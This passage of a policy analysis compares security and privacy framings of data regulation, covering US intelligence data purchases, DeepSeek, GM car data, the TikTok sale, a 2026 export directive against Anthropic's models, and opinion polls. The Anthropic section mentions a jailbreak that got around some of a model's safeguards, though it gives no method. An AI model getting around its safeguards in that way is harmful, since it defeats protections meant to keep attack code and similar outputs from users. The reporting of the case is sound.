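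For years the public learned about this buying mostly through records requests, leaks and questions from senators. According to EPIC's *ODNI Releases Partially Declassified Report on Data Purchases* (2023), the ODNI panel's 2022 report became public, partly declassified, only after EPIC requested it under the Freedom of Information Act. Wyden credited Avril Haines, then the intelligence director, with keeping a promise to publish it. The panel found that the agencies were buying more and more data but did not know how much they had, what types it included or what they were doing with it. According to the Office of Senator Ron Wyden, ODNI did not even know which agencies were buying Americans' data. Even without secrecy, officials at that point had no totals to publish.

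In January 2024, Wyden released a letter in which the NSA acknowledged buying records of domestic internet traffic, though not the content of messages. In May 2025, The Intercept (2025) used contract documents to show that ODNI was planning a single web portal where spy agencies could search purchased data and analyze it with AI tools. According to the documents, the portal would include highly sensitive data that someone could misuse to cause people "substantial harm, embarrassment, and inconvenience".

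### The intelligence agencies' first public report

ODNI published its first report on how the intelligence agencies acquire commercial data in September 2026. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement's Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) describes the report as short. It explained the rules that agencies follow, gave new statistics on how much sensitive data they buy, and described some of the ways they use the data. It gave only part of what they spend on it, so readers cannot work out the total cost. The report is still a clear improvement on 2023, when the agencies had no such statistics to give.

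The report follows from a policy that the intelligence director's office adopted to replace a May 2024 framework. *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data* (2026) summarizes the policy as amended in February 2025. Agencies must assess and approve sensitive purchases, protect the data and keep records. They report every year to their own leaders and to Congress, and every two years to the public, so the next public report would be due in 2028.

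The intelligence agencies are among the most secretive in the government, but they publish more often about the surveillance that Congress has made them count. In April 2026, ODNI (2026) released its thirteenth yearly report on the use of powers such as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which governs spying inside the United States on behalf of intelligence agencies. A purchase requires no surveillance order, so there is no order to count.

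A public report required only by an internal policy is also easier to stop than one required by law, because a later intelligence director can change the policy. Congress has shown some interest in the subject. A committee sent the full U.S. Senate an intelligence bill with a section titled "Report on sensitive commercially available information".

European governments face a similar problem. The European technology think tank interface has urged the bodies that oversee intelligence services to publish as much about data purchases as the law allows. It also wants them to check regularly why the services use the data, and to demand more detailed records of searches where necessary.

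### The FBI and other law enforcement agencies

Sherman thinks the intelligence agencies' report has widened a transparency gap between them and federal law enforcement, which does not publish comparable information about its data purchases. Spy agencies now tell the public more about buying data than the agencies whose work ends in open court, which is the reverse of what a simple version of the secrecy prediction would suggest. Sherman wants Congress to require law enforcement agencies to disclose what they buy and how they use it.

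At a Senate hearing on March 18, 2026, Wyden asked the FBI's director, Kash Patel, to commit to not buying Americans' location data. Patel replied that the FBI "uses all tools", according to FedScoop (2026), and confirmed that it pays for data that it uses in its operations. He said the purchases were consistent with the Constitution and the 1986 privacy act and had produced "some valuable intelligence" (quoted in Uren, 2026). Biometric Update's *FBI, DIA pressed on purchases of Americans’ phone location data* describes similar questions from Wyden to the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Uren thinks the danger that the government will abuse purchased data used to be theoretical and now feels more immediate.

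The Justice Department enforces a rule against selling location data to China, while the FBI, which is part of the department, buys data on Americans. Because the FBI is both a police force and a member of the intelligence community, the September report may cover some of its purchases, but probably not those it makes for ordinary criminal investigations.

Criminal defendants may not learn that investigators bought their location history, because investigators can use the data only to find a lead and then collect other evidence to show the court. People whose records turn up in a search but who are never charged are even less likely to find out.

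The brokers' filings in California show which companies have the federal government or law enforcement as a customer, but they do not identify the agency or what it bought.

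## Which remedies are chosen: bans, sales, fines or repairs

People who never learn that a company passed on their data cannot ask for a remedy, so they depend on what officials order. Officials can ban a product, force its owner to sell it, fine a company or make it change its practices. Securitization theory suggests that when officials treat a harm as a security threat, they will act against foreign companies and leave domestic ones alone. DeepSeek, connected cars and TikTok provide a rough test, because in each case some officials used privacy or consumer law while others used security measures.

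### DeepSeek: two privacy regulators and a ban on official phones

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days. According to its privacy policy, the company stored their data in China. On January 28 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, sent the company questions. DeepSeek answered that it had never entered the Italian market, had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU data protection law.

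The Garante found that DeepSeek's website still worked for people in Italy who had already registered. Its order, Garante privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists several breaches of EU law. The privacy policy was available only in English and gave no clear legal ground for each use of the data. DeepSeek had no EU representative and stored the data in China without the required safeguards. On January 30 the authority ordered the company to immediately stop processing data about people in Italy. It also opened a full investigation and called the company's answers "entirely unsatisfactory" in a press release, Garante privacy's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025).

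The Garante was enforcing privacy law, but its order amounted to a ban for Italian users. It did not tell DeepSeek to delete the data it already had. DeepSeek had 60 days to appeal and faced criminal and administrative penalties if it disobeyed, though Italy would struggle to enforce them against a company with no European representative. The company's nationality does not explain the severity, because the Garante had also blocked ChatGPT, an American product, for about a month in 2023, until OpenAI explained its data use more clearly, let people object to it and added an age check.

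Italy's competition authority, which also enforces consumer law, had more success with DeepSeek on a narrower complaint. It opened a case in June 2025 because the chatbot did not clearly warn users that it could invent facts, and closed the case after the company committed to clearer warnings.

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission won the most concessions from DeepSeek. CADE's *Privacy violations* reports that the commission found the company had sent users' data to at least three firms in China and one in the United States without clear consent. One recipient, a cloud service called Volcano Engine that is linked to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, received the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law and stopped new downloads in South Korea on February 15, 2025.

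DeepSeek made the changes over the next ten weeks. On March 17 it let users opt out, after the commission raised concerns about how the company used their data, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025) reported. On April 10 it stopped sending prompts to Volcano. It had claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but never asked users their age, so it added an age check during the inspection. The commission then recommended that it delete the prompts it had transferred, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). If DeepSeek accepted within ten days, the recommendations would count as a formal order, and the company would have to report what it had done.

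On April 28 DeepSeek published a revised privacy policy with a Korean version, and downloads resumed. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* describes this as partial acceptance of the commission's recommendations. Outsiders cannot check that Volcano's copies of the prompts are gone. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded in November 2025.

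American officials mostly treated DeepSeek as a security problem. Texas banned it from state government devices on January 31, 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. Several federal bodies, including the Navy, told their staff not to use it. None of these bans required the company to change anything. Texans could still ask DeepSeek medical questions on their personal phones, and the company could handle the answers as before.

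The states were acting only as employers, as the armed services were when they turned off advertising IDs. A ban also addresses a risk that the Korean changes cannot remove, because the Chinese government could demand whatever DeepSeek stores in China, however clear its privacy policy is. South Korea used both approaches. Its defense and foreign ministries blocked DeepSeek on their own computers in February 2025, while the privacy commission was negotiating on behalf of everyone else.

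### Car data: General Motors and the Chinese supplier

General Motors (GM) offered drivers a feature called Smart Driver, which recorded hard braking, speeding and late-night trips. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process, collected drivers' precise locations as often as every three seconds, and sold the data without their consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, whose reports insurers used to set prices or refuse coverage.

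In March 2024 *The New York Times* reported on GM's data sales. GM soon stopped sending data to the two main buyers, LexisNexis and Verisk, and shut down Smart Driver. The FTC didn't announce its case until January 2025, so the newspaper probably deserves more credit than the agency for ending the practice.

The FTC's order, which became final in January 2026, mainly stops GM from resuming its sharing of drivers' data. For five years, GM may not give consumer reporting agencies data on drivers' locations or behavior. For 20 years, it must get express consent before it collects or shares data from connected cars, with exceptions such as helping emergency services. Drivers can ask GM for a copy of their data, ask it to delete the data, and switch off precise location tracking if the car allows it. The order does not apply to other carmakers, and the FTC collected no money.

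In May 2026, GM agreed to pay California $12.75 million, less than an hour of the company's revenue. Civil penalties under California's privacy law go to public funds, so such a payment punishes the company but does not reimburse the drivers whose data it sold.

The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars restricts technology based on who makes it. It covers the systems that connect passenger vehicles to the outside world, such as cellular and Bluetooth units, and self-driving software. Starting with the 2027 model year, carmakers may not sell new cars containing such software if the supplier has close enough ties to China or Russia. The ban on connection hardware begins with the 2030 model year. A manufacturer controlled from either country may not sell new connected cars in the United States, even if it builds them there. Companies can apply for permission to make an otherwise forbidden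 deal.

This rule gives drivers no right to see their data, delete it or refuse its collection. An American carmaker using only American parts could send braking records to insurers every day without breaking it. The rule also doesn't cover cars already on the road. But Commerce officials were also worried that a hostile government could use a supplier's access to interfere with cars remotely. GM's order does nothing about that, because a consent form can't protect a driver from a malicious software update.

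It is too early to say how much effect the Commerce rule has had. Cars from the 2027 model year have only recently gone on sale, and a 100 percent tariff on Chinese electric cars had already kept Chinese brands almost entirely out of the American market. So far the rule has mainly made carmakers trace who writes their software.

### TikTok: a forced sale that took a year longer than the law allowed

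The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which President Biden signed in April 2024, gave ByteDance until January 19, 2025, to sell TikTok, which has about 170 million American users. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept the app available risked penalties of up to $5,000 for each American user. Users themselves faced no penalty, and the law entitled them to a copy of their data, including their posts, if they asked for it before a ban took effect.

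In 2022 ByteDance had instead proposed a repair, an agreement under which the American company Oracle would store US data and inspect the software, and the government could shut the app down if TikTok broke its promises. Officials turned this down because they did not trust ByteDance to comply and doubted that anyone could check whether it did. TikTok had about two billion lines of code, and Oracle had estimated that reviewing them would take three years.

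The Supreme Court upheld the law on January 17, 2025, without dissent. The government had argued that China could use TikTok to collect sensitive data on Americans and to secretly influence what they watched. The Court relied only on the data concern, and concluded that Congress would have passed the law for that reason alone. This allowed it to treat the law as neutral about the content of speech and apply a less demanding First Amendment test, which requires a law to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not to burden much more speech than necessary.

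The justices deferred heavily to Congress and the executive. They accepted officials' reasonable inference, based on substantial evidence, that China might take Americans' data from TikTok, and did not require proof that it had already done so. When TikTok objected that other companies collect similar data, the Court replied that the government need not solve the whole problem at once, and that TikTok's size and exposure to Chinese control justified singling it out. The Court also stressed that its ruling was narrow and that a law aimed at another platform would need its own analysis.

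The government had also submitted classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, but the Court based its decision on the public record alone. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to welcome that choice, because secret evidence raises obvious constitutional concerns. In this respect, treating the case as a security matter did not give the government the privileges that critics of the approach fear.

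Wang and Lee, in *The Exception That Persists*, are more worried about courts' deference to officials. Courts had already deferred over equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but Wang and Lee argue that TikTok was the first major platform for speech where they did so. Restricting TikTok affects a huge amount of harmless material as well as anything that might threaten security. They also criticize Congress for using foreign ownership as the legal basis for acting instead of dealing with the weak privacy protections in the American data economy.

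The law then went unenforced for a year. TikTok shut down in the United States on the night of January 18, 2025, and came back the next day after Trump, who was about to take office, promised to delay the ban. The law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well under way. Trump instead signed five orders between January and September telling the Justice Department not to enforce it. As president he was responsible for national security, yet he left the app in ByteDance's hands. That may have been a sensible way to get a sale, but it is hard to reconcile with Congress's description of the app as an urgent danger.

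The TikTok deal closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX each took 15 percent of a new joint venture with a majority-American board. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent at which the law treats a company as foreign-controlled. The venture is responsible for protecting US user data and moderating content, and it retrains the recommendation algorithm on American data inside Oracle's cloud. ByteDance also kept the online shopping and advertising businesses.

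Much of this resembles the repair that officials refused in 2022, with Oracle again guarding the data. The big difference is that ByteDance no longer controls the company making the promises. The law forbids the two businesses to cooperate on the algorithm or share data, and outsiders cannot easily judge how separate they are.

The sale did not give users more privacy. When the deal closed, TikTok asked them to accept a new privacy policy. The old policy stated that the app did not collect Americans' precise locations, but the new one allows it, depending on the user's settings. TikTok may also record what people type into its AI tools and use their data to target advertisements outside the app. These practices are common among American social media companies. The Supreme Court had upheld the law to protect Americans' data, but the new American-led owner may collect more of it than ByteDance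 did.

Consumer law had not obviously done better. The FTC's 2019 settlement over children's data required TikTok to obey the children's privacy law and take down videos made by children under 13. In August 2024 the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, sued TikTok for breaking that order by knowingly letting children open ordinary accounts. If the allegation is true, the settlement had not corrected the practice, even with a penalty. In Europe, the Irish data protection regulator fined TikTok €530 million in May 2025, mostly because staff in China had access to European users' data. It gave the company six months to comply or stop the transfers. The decision addressed nearly the same danger as the American law but left TikTok's owner in place. TikTok said it would appeal.

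### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

When the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic in June 2026, officials warned from the outset that foreign military intelligence services would use American AI models for hacking. Although they were not reframing a consumer harm, the case shows how far a security remedy can reach when the supplier is American.

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, the public version of Mythos, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organizations. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around some of Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the jailbreak with White House officials on Friday, June 12, according to Sy and Hudgins in *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. At 5:21 that afternoon Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring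 a license before any foreign national, wherever they lived, could have access to either model.

The rule applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that day, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

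Lutnick relied on two legal powers, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a license for a particular export, if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in countries such as China or Russia will get the item. Commerce had regularly sent such "is informed" letters about shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), but it had never sent one covering every foreign person in the world.

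Lawyers doubted that using a chatbot counts as an export. Customers send a prompt and receive an answer, and the model never leaves the company's servers. Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treat remote use of cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought the department lacked that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers the best counterargument, that a rival could ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers. It finds this weak, because under the same regulations releasing a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even if someone could laboriously reconstruct the code from the program.

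In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) was more sympathetic to the government's legal case. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. Commerce would then have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, called the jailbreak grave and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico export controls were "a last resort" after hours of pleading. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described a narrow technique that had found a few minor, previously known flaws. The company later found in tests that other models, including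 some of its own weaker ones, could identify the same flaws. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions.

Anthropic's tests are the more detailed evidence, but they come from the company whose product was at stake, and the government has not published its own assessment. The two were also already in conflict. In February the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic lost its challenge to that label in a federal appeals court in September, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Nobody has shown that this dispute influenced the export order, and the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies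 of the administration denied it.

American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure regained access first. On June 26 Lutnick allowed a selected group of them to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and also allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it. The version with fewer safeguards therefore came back before the public one. Allied countries, whose cyber defenders had also lost the models, still had no access. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the loss had caused uncertainty among them. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

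In exchange, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocks more of programmers' harmless requests, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It also promised government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

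Customers had little legal recourse. Congress exempted most export control decisions from the law that normally requires agencies to give notice, take comments and defend decisions in court, as U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) sets out. People can still sue on the grounds that an agency exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on the first of these grounds in Washington on June 23. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from Legion's law firm. No court ruled on whether the directive was legal, so the department can issue a similar one again.

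In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the directive and did not need to (S&P Global, 2026). He denied that a phone call had prompted it and said that CAISI handles assessments of this kind. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. That finding makes the missing assessment more important, though it doesn't prove the directive was a mistake, since good safeguards can still have a serious flaw.

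Kessler also told members that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary testing process under EO 14409. Developers will probably consider that when deciding whether to volunteer. On June 26 OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, without a public order.

### Blocking a supplier or correcting a practice

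| Measure | Frame | What ordinary users got | What happened to the practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's DeepSeek order | Consumer | A block, with no deletion | No public sign that DeepSeek fixed the breaches in response |
| South Korea's DeepSeek case | Consumer | An opt-out, an age check and a Korean privacy policy | DeepSeek stopped sending prompts to Volcano |
| US device bans on DeepSeek | Security | Nothing | The bans did not require any change |
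| FTC order against GM | Consumer | Rights to see and delete data, and to refuse tracking | GM had already stopped, and may not resume freely |
| Connected-car rule | Security | Some protection from foreign interference, but no data rights | Carmakers must replace some suppliers but may collect the same data |
| TikTok law | Security | The same app under new owners | Control moved, and data collection could grow |

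The security measures in these pairs did not change how American companies handle data, as the theory predicts. The consumer measures more often gave people a remedy they could use. But Italy and South Korea applied the same frame to DeepSeek in the same months and got very different results. DeepSeek wanted to keep its Korean users and cooperated with the regulator there, whereas it told Italy that Italian law did not apply to it.

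Blocking a product can also be a way of correcting it, if officials say what would end the block. OpenAI got ChatGPT back in Italy by making changes, and Anthropic got its models back the same way, though it had to find out the conditions in private talks. The device bans and the car rule give Chinese suppliers no such way out, because the objection is to their government's power over them. Rewriting consent forms would not resolve that objection, since a company cannot make promises on Beijing's behalf. Where that power is the real danger, changing the supplier makes sense, and the American government had a reasonable case for refusing TikTok's 2022 offer. It had much less reason to leave the new owner free to collect whatever the old one could.

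The Anthropic directive doesn't fit the prediction well. Lutnick used security law against an American company, which had to change its product for American users too. But officials reached the company only through its foreign customers, and an AI service sold only to Americans would have been harder to stop with the same powers.

These are a few well-known cases, so they may not be typical. When the framing changed, so did the country, the law and often the harm. For example, the FTC's children's privacy case against TikTok was about parental consent, while the divestiture law was about Chinese control of the app. The American bans on DeepSeek were rules for government staff, which no privacy regulator would have written. A fairer test would hold the conduct and the regulator constant and vary only the supplier's nationality. The Texas suits against Chinese, Korean and Japanese television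 makers come closer to that than any of these pairs.

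## Does the security frame win lasting support?

Survey researchers can invent apps, so they can isolate the effect of a supplier's nationality better than a comparison of the Texas suits can. Their results help test whether talk of foreign threats persuades people. Congress gave the TikTok and data laws what Roe calls formal support, while polls measure whether the public agreed.

### Which features make Americans want an app banned

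In *The Politics of Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps*, Raess, Zeng and Musgrave surveyed about 1,500 Americans in November 2024 on which foreign apps the government should ban. They used a conjoint analysis, in which people judge invented products whose features vary at random, so researchers can work out how much each feature matters.

Geopolitical concerns had the most influence. Respondents were less willing to ban an app that posed little risk to the US military, intelligence agencies or American corporate interests, or that came from a democracy. They were also more lenient toward apps that protected privacy well, created jobs, or came from countries that gave American companies similar access. Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers, as did older and younger people, which the researchers call a "hidden consensus". An earlier abstract of the study, *U.S. Public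 Opinion and Government Regulation of Foreign Social Media Apps* (2025), gives the exact sample size as 1,494. Neither abstract reports the effects in percentage points, so it is unclear how far security outweighed privacy.

The study's results favor the security frame, but the researchers told participants how risky each app was. In a real dispute, people have to decide whether to believe the officials who call an app dangerous.

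### The TikTok framing experiment

Tran, Diep and Booth (2025), in *National security versus freedom of speech*, tested the effect of framing in an online survey experiment with 498 people who did not use TikTok. The survey presented a national ban on the app as a matter of either national security or free speech.

People who considered TikTok a greater threat were more likely to support a ban, but only if they had seen the security version. Worry about free speech lowered support whichever version people saw. When participants explained their opinions, they tended to use the language of the version they had read.

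The security version therefore seems to have made people apply a worry they already had to the ban, without creating that worry or raising total support for a ban. Concern about free speech affected opinions without any such prompting, which suggests that it is sturdier than the security worry.

The experiment doesn't show how TikTok users would respond to a security message. *Fewer Americans now support TikTok ban* (McClain, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 45 percent of non-users supported a ban, compared with 12 percent of users. Users would lose an app they enjoy, and some earn money from it. Among opponents of a ban, 67 percent of users said a major reason was the lack of evidence that TikTok is a threat, compared with 51 percent of non-users. Users would probably resist a security message more than non-users would. A single survey also can't show whether a message's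 effect lasts.

### Support for a TikTok ban fell by a third

Pew asked the same question four times over two years. Pew Research Center's *8 facts about Americans and TikTok* (2026) brings the results together:

| Survey | Support a ban | Oppose | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 50% | 22% | 28% |
| October 2023 | 38% | 27% | 35% |
| August 2024 | 32% | 28% | 39% |
| March 2025 | 34% | 32% | 33% |

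The 2025 figures are still Pew's latest on a ban, and the sale in January 2026 made the question largely moot. The share of adults who considered TikTok a national security threat also fell, from 59 percent in May 2023 to 49 percent in the 2025 survey, and the share who called it a major threat fell from 29 to 21 percent. The share who saw any threat fell most among Republicans, from 70 to 54 percent, compared with 53 to 46 percent among Democrats. Trump's decision to rescue the app may have influenced Republicans, though these surveys can't establish that.

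Most of the fall in public support for a ban came between March and October 2023. Congress later passed its law by a wide margin anyway, and public support did not recover.

The app's growing popularity explains little of the decline. The share of adults using TikTok rose from 33 percent in 2023 to 37 percent in 2025. Given the 33-point gap in support between users and non-users, that four-point rise would lower overall support by only a little more than one point. Support also fell among both users and non-users.

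Among people who still wanted a ban in 2025, 83 percent cited data security as a major reason and 75 percent cited Chinese ownership. Data security can be a consumer concern or a national security concern, since someone who worries about it may be thinking of hackers or advertisers as well as the Chinese government. Among opponents, 74 percent said a major reason was that a ban would restrict free speech.

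Support also varies a good deal with question wording. In early 2023, researchers for The National Interest's *Regulate or Ban TikTok?* showed people one of two statements about Chinese-owned social media apps. About two-thirds agreed that the government should regulate the apps, but support was at least nine points lower when the statement said "banned". Morning Consult's *Most Americans Oppose Bans on Social Media Apps* (2023) found that people who disliked app bans in general were much more open to them when the owner was hostile to the United States. In a May 2024 Navigator Research survey of 1,000 registered voters, more people opposed a TikTok ban than supported it, but nearly half were in favor after the pollsters explained the ban.

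People also accept narrow security measures more readily than broad ones. In AP-NORC's *Most adults support banning TikTok on government devices* (2024), 56 percent backed a ban on official phones and computers, while the public split evenly on a national ban. About six in ten were extremely or very concerned about a consumer issue, the amount of time children and teenagers spend on the app.

That worry now has more public support than the security case for a ban ever had in Pew's surveys. Pew Research Center's *Majority of Americans support banning social media for kids under 16* reports that nearly six in ten of 9,750 adults surveyed in mid-2026 favored such a ban. The comparison is a little unfair to the security frame, because adults can support a children's ban without giving up their own accounts.

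### AI rules and the race with China

Polls on AI have measured public support for the argument Abiri criticized, that a country must give up rules to win a technological race. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of adults wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9 percent preferred speed. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats chose the rules. Gallup ran the survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that is concerned with American technological strength and had no obvious reason to want this result.

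Later polls mentioned China explicitly. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling firm Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Support was weaker among Republicans than Democrats, but more Republicans favored regulation than opposed it.

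These voters did care about China. In a March 2025 survey by the same firm, majorities wanted to keep America's lead and to slow China's progress. In the Gallup survey, 79 percent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Gallup also found that support for AI-enabled weapons depended on whether other nations built them first. Americans are evidently more willing to accept new weapons than weaker rules in response to a foreign rival.

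The wording limits what these polls can show. Gallup put "AI safety and data security" into one question, so someone who wanted protection from a careless company and someone who feared Chinese hackers would have given the same answer. Gallup did not ask which rules people had in mind. "More slowly" is also easy to accept for someone who doesn't know what they would lose from a delay. People might answer differently if the question described a specific loss, such as a late medical treatment or a weaker military.

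A poll by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, allows a rough comparison between the two frames. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the group surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June through opt-in online panels. Mandatory safety testing of advanced models before release got 71 percent support, while federal national-security testing of advanced models got 59 percent, the lowest of eight wordings on oversight.

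| Proposal | All voters | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory pre-release safety testing | 71% | 72% | 72% |
| National-security testing by the government | 59% | 56% | 65% |

The security version was less popular in both parties, and it opened a nine-point gap between them. Republicans were also 11 points more likely than Democrats to support export controls on AI. In Congress, by contrast, security language helped bring the parties together on data sales. But the two testing questions differ in more than the word "security", since one makes the tests mandatory and the other puts the government in charge of them. The group's most popular option, which won 78 percent against "no regulation", mentioned AI-made bioweapons and systems that escape human control, so its supporters may have been motivated as much by security fears as by a wish for consumer protection.

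*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a conjoint study in seven countries, found a similar preference for safety. On average, people favored safety over innovation for AI in workplaces, policing and the military. They also preferred international to national regulation, most clearly for military AI. If thinking about security simply made people rally behind their own government, they should have leaned toward national regulation of military AI.

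A British survey provides a cleaner test of the effect of naming a rival. *UK Compass* draws on this December 2025 survey of 2,911 adults, whom the pollsters split at random into three groups. They asked each group how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI.

| Wording | "Extremely" or "very" important | "Not very important at all" |
|---|---|---|
| No rival named | 53% | 7% |
| "rather than relying on technologies from the United States" | 63% | 5% |
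| "before China does" | 55% | 10% |

Naming China raised support among some people and lowered it among others, so overall support hardly changed. Support rose by 20 points among 2024 voters for the right-wing party Reform UK and fell by 8 points among Green voters. The Green result is uncertain because only about 6 percent of the sample had voted Green, or perhaps 50 or 60 people per group. Worry about dependence on an ally changed public opinion far more than worry about an adversary. However, the question was about building AI, and people could answer it without thinking about rules.

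### The missing experiment on privacy and security

No published experiment appears to have given people the same data or AI rule and varied only whether the reason for it was privacy or national security, though some studies come close.

*Do People Around the World Care Where Their Data Are Stored* (2023) used people's choices about smartphones, banks, health apps, smart home devices and social media to compare how much they value different limits on data sharing. One option allowed no sharing at all, and another allowed sharing at home and abroad except with China and Russia. Comparing the two can separate a wish for privacy from a wish to keep data away from hostile states. But the study measures how people value their own data, and they might vote differently on a law that applies to everyone.

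In *US-China Tech Decoupling Increases Willingness to Share Personal Data in China*, Lee, Larsen and Wu reminded randomly chosen Chinese internet users of either the AI competition with the United States or American sanctions on Chinese technology companies. The reminders made people more willing to share personal data with companies and the government, especially men and people with college degrees. The researchers think nationalism is the likely reason. Their registered plan, *Tech Competition, Nationalism, and Data Privacy Perception*, also randomly told some people about privacy violations by companies, which makes it the closest design to a direct comparison of the two frames.

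Americans may react differently, because their officials usually present rivalry as a reason to keep data from foreigners. Still, the result should worry anyone who hopes to pass a general privacy law with security arguments, because people who think of their data as a national resource may object less when domestic companies collect it.

A proper test would describe one bill, for example a ban on selling precise phone locations. Some people would read that stalkers use the data, some that foreign spies do, some both reasons and some neither. Half of each group would learn that the bill stops sales to every buyer, and half that it stops only foreign sales. The researchers would then need to measure:

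- whether people support the bill, and whether they would still want it to cover American buyers after reading about spies;
- whether they would accept secrecy or broken rules in enforcing it, which is the Copenhagen School's test;
- whether their support survives a counterargument, and whether it is still there some months later.

The sample should include people who use the products in question. To detect a five-point difference reliably, researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group. The TikTok experiment had 498 people in total.

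### An emergency that presidents renew every May

Officials can keep a security measure in force without public support. TikTok was unusual in getting so much attention from pollsters. Chander (2026), in *The National Security Internet*, calls TikTok the visible edge of a much larger change that governments are making mostly through obscure administrative processes, in areas such as connected cars and AI models. Chander also warns of retaliation, and China has its own program to remove American technology. Retaliation could help such measures last, since each government can cite the other's restrictions to justify keeping its own.

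The bulk data rule depends on one of these obscure processes. Its legal basis is the national emergency over foreign technology declared on May 15, 2019. A national emergency ends automatically on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice continuing it in the preceding 90 days and sends the notice to Congress, according to a message from Biden reprinted in Cabling Installation & Maintenance's *White House extends ICT supply chain emergency declaration* (2023). Congress does not have to vote on the renewal. It can end an emergency early by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

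Presidents have renewed this national emergency seven times, Trump in 2020, 2025 and 2026 and Biden in each year from 2021 to 2024. The latest renewal, the White House's *Notice of May 11, 2026* (2026), is only a few sentences long. It repeats that foreign technology poses an "unusual and extraordinary threat" but does not mention personal data or explain what the government has done with its powers. Trump gave Congress the same reasons in *House Document 119-156* (2026).

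Defenders of the security frame can fairly point out that the emergency has lasted through two changes of party in the White House, while the consumer bureau's data broker proposal did not last through one. But presidents routinely renew emergencies of every kind. They have renewed the one Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. A president who lets an emergency lapse risks blame if something then goes wrong, and renewing it takes only a signed notice.

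Enforcement costs money, but in the same year that Trump renewed the emergency, the administration requested none for the Justice Department program that depends on it. The emergency must also be renewed every year. If no renewal notice appears by May 15, 2027, the department will lose the emergency powers behind the rule, even if nobody in Congress or the public has asked for that.

PADFAA has no such deadline, and Licata's proposal to write the bulk data rule into law would free that rule from the yearly notice too. But a statute doesn't guarantee enforcement, as Trump's handling of the TikTok law showed.
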